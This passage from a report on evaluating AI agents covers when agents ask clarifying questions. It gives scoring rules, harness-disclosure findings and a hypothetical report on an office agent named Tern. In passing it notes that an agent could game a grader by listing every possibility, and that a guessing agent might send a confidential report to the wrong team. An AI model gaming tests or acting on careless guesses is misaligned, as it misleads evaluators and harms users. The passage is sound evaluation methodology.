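However, an agent can also justify an answer without asking. It might find last month's report in the finance team's folder, which is good evidence that the evaluator may not have foreseen. Credit should depend on whether the agent had a sound source for the fact, and when only the user knows the fact, the agent should have to ask. Asking the right question doesn't guarantee a correct result, though. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents that asked about an omitted requirement then met it in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks, but in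 only 10 of 33 on information tasks. The reward should therefore require the agent both to get the fact from a sound source and to produce a correct result.

### Rules for awkward cases

If an agent asks a question on a complete task, the evaluator should first check that the task is complete. If it is, the agent gets the neutral reply, the run continues, and the grader marks the result as usual. The evaluator records a false alarm but does not lower the success rate. In an unattended test nobody replies, so the agent has to carry on or leave the work unfinished.

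An agent may also make a reasonable assumption and document it. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes between research agents that ask about a vague request, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing the vagueness. Evaluators should record these categories separately, because an agent that states its assumption gives the user a chance to correct it.

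In an unattended test, an agent that makes a reasonable assumption should pass. The grader then has to accept several outcomes, which Zhu and colleagues recommend whenever a successful agent could leave the environment in different states. When a user was available, an agent that assumed instead of asking should pass only if the user could easily change the result. A user can easily recolour a chart, but can't easily undo sending a confidential report to the wrong team. The agent must also state one specific assumption and act on it, since otherwise it could pass by listing every possibility.

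A question before an irreversible action should not lower the agent's score unless the user had already approved that exact step. Even then, the evaluator should count it separately from other false alarms, because many users would welcome a final check before the agent deletes their records. Huang and colleagues advise harness developers to let agents ask about a specific unresolved point before using a tool that depends on it. A question asked after the report has gone out should earn no credit.

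Tests that give the agent different permissions need separate results. *AgentEval* (2026) points out that changing permissions can change which behaviour is legitimate, whereas changing only the wording shouldn't. An agent with blanket approval to delete files has less reason to ask than one without it, so an average over both would be hard to interpret.

If the agent asks for information that is already in the files, the simulated user should withhold it and send the neutral reply, because supplying it would hide whether the agent can search. The evaluator then records a needless question. An exception makes sense when searching would take much longer than asking, as with ten years of e-mail. The evaluator could set a limit in advance, such as five minutes of searching by a person, and treat anything that would take longer to find as a fact that only the user has.

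Finally, an evaluator may discover that a task thought to be complete was ambiguous. An agent that asked about the gap was right to ask, so its question should no longer count as a false alarm. But passing only that agent would be unfair to others that may have failed after a reasonable guess, so the evaluator should fix the task and rescore every agent. If the evaluator changes the grader to accept another interpretation, regrading the saved results is enough. If the evaluator rewrites the instructions, every agent has to attempt the task again. When that is impossible, the evaluator should drop the task for all agents.

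NAAIMES recommends documenting such faults, considering whether to rerun the affected part, and numbering each version of a test. Readers can then tell whether a higher score came from a better agent or a corrected task.

### How much can an undisclosed setting matter?

Readers can't apply any of these rules to a published score unless they know how the evaluator ran the test. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the harness alone can change results. They tested three models of similar ability on 100 software repair tasks in three harnesses and ran each combination twice. The minimal harness couldn't retry after a tool failed. The improved one retried and kept a shorter history, and the full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state.

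| Model | Minimal harness (%) | Improved harness (%) | Full harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |

Each model comes first in one of the three harnesses, but by only 0.5 to 2.5 points. With 100 tasks, margins that small could easily be chance, so the changes in ranking are weak evidence that the best model depends on the harness. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raises scores by much more, 8.5 to 13 points. The researchers deliberately chose models with similar scores and harnesses that differed a lot, so the harness won't always matter more than the model.

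Rankings also shift when information is missing. Of the five models Huang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but came fourth and fifth on average with underspecified ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro was last with complete instructions and first when the goal was missing. A buyer could therefore choose the wrong model from a leaderboard that doesn't disclose whether its tasks give complete instructions.

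Such omissions are common. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. When several organisations reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

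Papers that introduce agent benchmarks also leave out many details. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored disclosure from 0 to 1. Eight agent benchmark papers averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four papers on older tests without agents. None of the eight fully specified the harness. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so a second reader might change the averages somewhat.

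Existing templates don't fully cover questions either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template has fields for the system prompt, the tools and the step limit, but none for who answers the agent's questions. Its list of failures includes refusals, loops and timeouts, but has no category for a run that ended with a question. Zhang and colleagues' "Harness Card" comes closer, since it covers how the harness escalates problems and where a human has to approve an action.

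### What to publish with a score

A report on an agent test should disclose at least the following:

- The exact wording of every prompt that mentions questions, assumptions or the user, including text built into the harness.
- Whether the agent had a question channel, and who or what answered.
- The answerer's policy: what it knew, what it could reveal, what it said when it had nothing to add, and how often it made mistakes.
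- The success rate with and without the channel, separately for complete and underspecified tasks.
- The number of questions per task, and how many of them obtained a necessary fact.
- The false-alarm rate on complete tasks.

The answerer's policy matters because a simulated user can spoil a result. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of the simulated user's answers contradicted the task. Cases with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. The tasks may have differed in difficulty, so the contradictions may not explain the whole gap.

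The report should also account for runs that ended without a result, including those that ended with a question. If each of Agent B's 55 questions in the 100-task example ends a run, its success rate is 80% without the unfinished runs and 36% with them. *AgentEval* handles a similar problem, runs that the available evidence can't settle, by reporting the success rate among settled runs together with the share of runs that were settled. A reader needs both figures, which for Agent B would be 80% and 45%.

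Most of this needn't add paperwork. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the harness write the details to a file after each run, because the gaps they found were omissions rather than false statements. Reuel and colleagues also warn that forms filled in by hand have never been widely adopted.

### A model report

In a hypothetical example, a company is deciding whether to give an office agent called Tern to staff who are at their desks. The evaluator has 100 tasks, each in a complete version and a version that lacks one fact only the user knows. Tern attempts every version three times with a question channel and three times without, for a total of 1,200 runs.

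| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To predict how well Tern works when a user is available |
| Prompt with the channel | "The user is at their desk. Use the question tool if you need something only they can tell you." |
| Prompt without the channel | "No user is available. State any assumption you make. If a wrong guess could do lasting harm, stop and say what you need." |
| Other text about questions | None in the harness |
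| Who answers | A simulated user that replies at once |
| What it may reveal | The missing fact, if Tern asks about it, and otherwise only a neutral reply |
| Errors by the simulated user | It wrongly refused 6 of 150 relevant questions in a check by two reviewers |
| Repairs | Two complete tasks turned out to be ambiguous, so the evaluator rewrote them and repeated all their runs |
| Test version | 1.1 |

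The results for the four combinations, with 300 runs in each, are:

| Result | Complete, no channel | Complete, with channel | Underspecified, no channel | Underspecified, with channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 79% | 15% | 55% |
| Stopped and said what was missing | 1% | 0% | 30% | 4% |
| Wrong | 14% | 16% | 47% | 32% |
| Ran out of time or crashed | 5% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| Questions per run | – | 0.14 | – | 0.90 |

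Tern obtained the missing fact in 62% of the underspecified runs with a channel. It asked at least one question in 12% of the complete runs, which is its false-alarm rate. Of its 312 questions, 186 obtained a necessary fact, for a precision of 60%. The standard error of each success rate is at most 5 percentage points if the three runs of a task count as one observation.

Under the rule for work with a person available, Tern scores 50% on underspecified tasks, because the rule excludes the 15 of its 165 correct results that were guesses. The channel hardly affected results on complete tasks, so almost all of its benefit came from supplying missing facts. When Tern had the missing fact, it succeeded in 150 of 186 runs, about as often as on complete tasks, so its main weakness is failing to ask.

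The company can also adjust the results to its own work. If one request in five lacks a necessary fact, Tern should get about 74% of tasks right with a user available and 67% without. Those seven extra successes per 100 tasks would take about 29 questions, or about four questions per extra success. If the company later considers running Tern overnight, it should look first at the 47% of underspecified runs in which Tern had nobody to ask and produced a wrong result.
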